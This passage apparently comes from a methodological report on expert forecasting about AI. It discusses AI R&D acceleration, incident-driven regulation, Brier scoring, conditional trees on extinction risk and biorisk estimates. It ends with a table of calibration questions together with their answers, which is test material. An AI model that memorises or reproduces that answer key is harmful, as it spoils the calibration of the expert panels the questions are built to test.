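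The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers another explanation. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and coding agents were still too weak to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, so it may have had the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's data fit the 2024 part of this account. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best models to April 2024, and its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes the acceleration in three of four measures to reasoning models.

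Tadepalli accepts that AI helped but disputes how much. METR credits AI with 80% of the speed-up, but he calculates that AI's share falls below half once research compute is counted. In his model, doubling research labour alone multiplies the rate of algorithmic progress by 2^0.55 = 1.46, while doubling both labour and compute doubles it. But he argues that faster researchers give a company a reason to buy more compute. If that is why Anthropic bought it, the extra compute is part of AI's total effect, though not of its direct effect.

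METR may be right, since it saw evidence that outsiders have not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. An outside panel can't settle the question from the order of events, but it could ask experts what each explanation predicts. If reinforcement learning caused a one-time jump, Anthropic's progress should continue at its new pace. If AI is speeding up its own development, the pace should rise again as the models improve, unless new ideas become harder to find just as quickly.

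Randomised experiments avoid this problem, and one has tested experts' predictions of how AI affects programmers' speed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 programmers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%, but the programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI. Both groups of experts got the sign of the effect wrong, though the result is a poor guide to today's agents because the tools dated from early 2025.

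### What accidents do to laws

Other fields have longer records than AI of how incidents affect regulation. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) compared American states that had a mass shooting with states that did not. In the year after a shooting, legislators in the affected state introduced 15% more gun bills. The number of new laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled where Republicans controlled the legislature, but the study found no significant effect on the laws passed where Democrats did.

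On a questionnaire that defines a moderate effect as a change of 10–50% and a strong one as over 50%, the rating these results support depends on what "regulation" means. If it means bills introduced, the effect is moderate. If it means new laws in Democratic states, the best rating may be 0. If it means new laws in Republican states, the effect is strong and negative, because shootings led to looser rules. A panel that rated the link 3 because "tragedies lead to laws" would have rated it too high in the first two cases and given it the wrong sign in the third.

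AI incidents may affect legislators differently from mass shootings, which divide American politicians along party lines more sharply than AI has so far. They are also harder to study because news of them reaches every state and country at once, leaving no unaffected group of legislators for comparison. A comparison could still work for local harms, such as an AI failure at one state's hospitals.

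### Turning a rating into a forecast

A rating of 3 for the effect of incidents on regulation is too vague for any event to contradict. The team can make the judgment testable by defining both events and asking for probabilities. An incident might be an AI failure that kills at least ten people in a given country in 2027, and regulation might be a national AI law that passes there by the end of 2029. The expert with the earlier numbers puts the probability of a law at 0.6 with an incident and 0.3 without one. The incident doubles the probability, which matches a rating of "strong". If she had said 0.4 and 0.3, the increase would be only a third, and the team could ask whether she meant "moderate".

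After the deadline, the team can score her forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the law passed, 0 if not). Lower is better. For comparison, the team also scores 0.39, the forecast she would give without knowing whether there had been an incident.

| What happened | Her conditional forecast | Its squared error | Squared error of 0.39 |
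|---|---|---|---|
| Incident, law | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Incident, no law | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| No incident, law | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| No incident, no law | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

In the first and last rows, the conditional forecast has a smaller error than the 0.39, but one result is weak evidence. If all her probabilities are right, including the 0.3 for an incident, her conditional forecasts will have an average error of 0.219 and the 0.39 an average error of 0.238. This gap of 0.019 is small compared with the chance variation in a single case. A team would need about 200 independent cases like this one before it could expect the gap to be twice its standard error. It could collect forecasts for many countries and years, but neighbouring countries copy each other's laws, so their results are not independent.

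The team also sees each country either with an incident or without one, but not both. If an incident occurs, the team can score her 0.6 but cannot learn whether a law would have passed anyway. Her causal claim is about the difference between 0.6 and 0.3, so testing it requires both countries with incidents and countries without them.

Even with enough countries, the score tests association, not causation. An expert who thinks AI progress produces both incidents and laws can give the same 0.6 and 0.3 as one who thinks incidents lead to laws, and both will always get the same score. The team can come closer to testing causation by choosing incidents whose timing has little to do with AI progress or politics, such as failures caused by an unusual storm.

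### Paths to human extinction

Forecasts of human extinction can't be scored if they come true, and there are no past cases to learn from. The Forecasting Research Institute has therefore tried to find earlier events that would indicate whether extinction is becoming more likely. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) about which events would most change their view of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The answers form a tree whose branches show how the estimated risk changes if each event happens or doesn't.

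The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the risk of extinction given each possible answer. By these estimates, the average tree question resolving by 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

An invented example shows what "informative" means here. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1%. She gives an event a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and thinks the risk is 4% if it happens and 0.25% if it doesn't. Learning the answer should reduce her expected squared error by

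0.2 × 0.8 × (0.04 − 0.0025)² = 0.000225

Her expected error before learning the answer was 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so this question reduces it by about 2%. A question would not reduce her expected error if she would stay at 1% whatever the answer.

The trees are a good way for a team to choose questions, but they don't show that the experts are right about what the answers mean. The ninefold advantage comes from eight people's judgments of how their own views would change. An informative event also doesn't have to be a cause. A fire alarm is evidence of a fire but doesn't contribute to it, and an expert might likewise see a serious loss-of-control incident as a sign of danger already present.

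The institute later used conditional forecasts to study a nearer danger, human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), it surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. With safeguards on AI models and on the sale of synthetic DNA, that estimate fell to 0.4%.

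Most of the experts expected AI to reach that ability only after 2030, but tests during the study showed that OpenAI's o3 model already had it. Their forecast of the effect on epidemics will take far longer to check. If the annual risk is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97%, and if it is 1.5%, the chance is 86%. Ten years without one would be weak evidence about which figure is right.

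For paths to extinction, then, a team can score forecasts of the early events but should treat ratings of the last link as opinion. In November 2025 the institute also began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a survey that regularly asks experts for forecasts about AI, many of them short-term. A team could use such questions to see who forecasts the early steps well.

### Calibration questions for an AI panel

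The questions below have known answers as of December 2026, and they suit Roger Cooke's method, in which experts give a low, middle and high value for each question. The organisers should name the study in each question, because what a study reported is a fact even where its interpretation is disputed.

| Question | Answer | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate efficiency gains of several improvements to a small language model and got 21.7. What gain did they measure when they combined the improvements? | 7.9 | Experiment |
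| In the same study, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer at an easy target. How many times as much did it need at the harder target? | 29 | Experiment |
| Luca and colleagues measured how much a mass shooting raised the number of gun bills in a state in the next year. By what percentage? | 15% | Comparison of states |
| Mertens and colleagues compared models from the same developer, allowing for compute and release date. How many times as efficient with compute was a model at the 90th percentile as one at the 10th? | 41 | Statistical estimate |
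| By their estimate, how many times less compute did a given score need in late 2024 than in early 2023, because of algorithmic progress shared by all developers? | 7.5 | Statistical estimate |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 on Anthropic's capability index. What did 3.7 Sonnet score, with almost the same ability to predict text before reinforcement learning? | 140 | Company data |
| By what percentage did Epoch AI find that progress in the best models sped up in April 2024? | 90% | Trend |
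| METR measures the length of task, in skilled human time, that AI completes half the time. How many months did it take to double, by METR's November 2026 estimate? | 3.6 | Trend |

The last answer comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The team should replace any question whose answer its experts are likely to remember. The experiment with the 16 programmers is too well known to use.

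Only the first three questions test causal judgment rigorously, so the team should score them separately and write more like them. Eight questions is also the minimum for Cooke's method. The best additions are experiments that a company or university has finished but not yet published, because nobody can look up the answers. The team can also ask the experts to predict results that will be known before the study ends. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its compute. Before Anthropic updates these figures, the experts could predict the new values and estimate how much a change in AI's share of the research would change the speed of that research.
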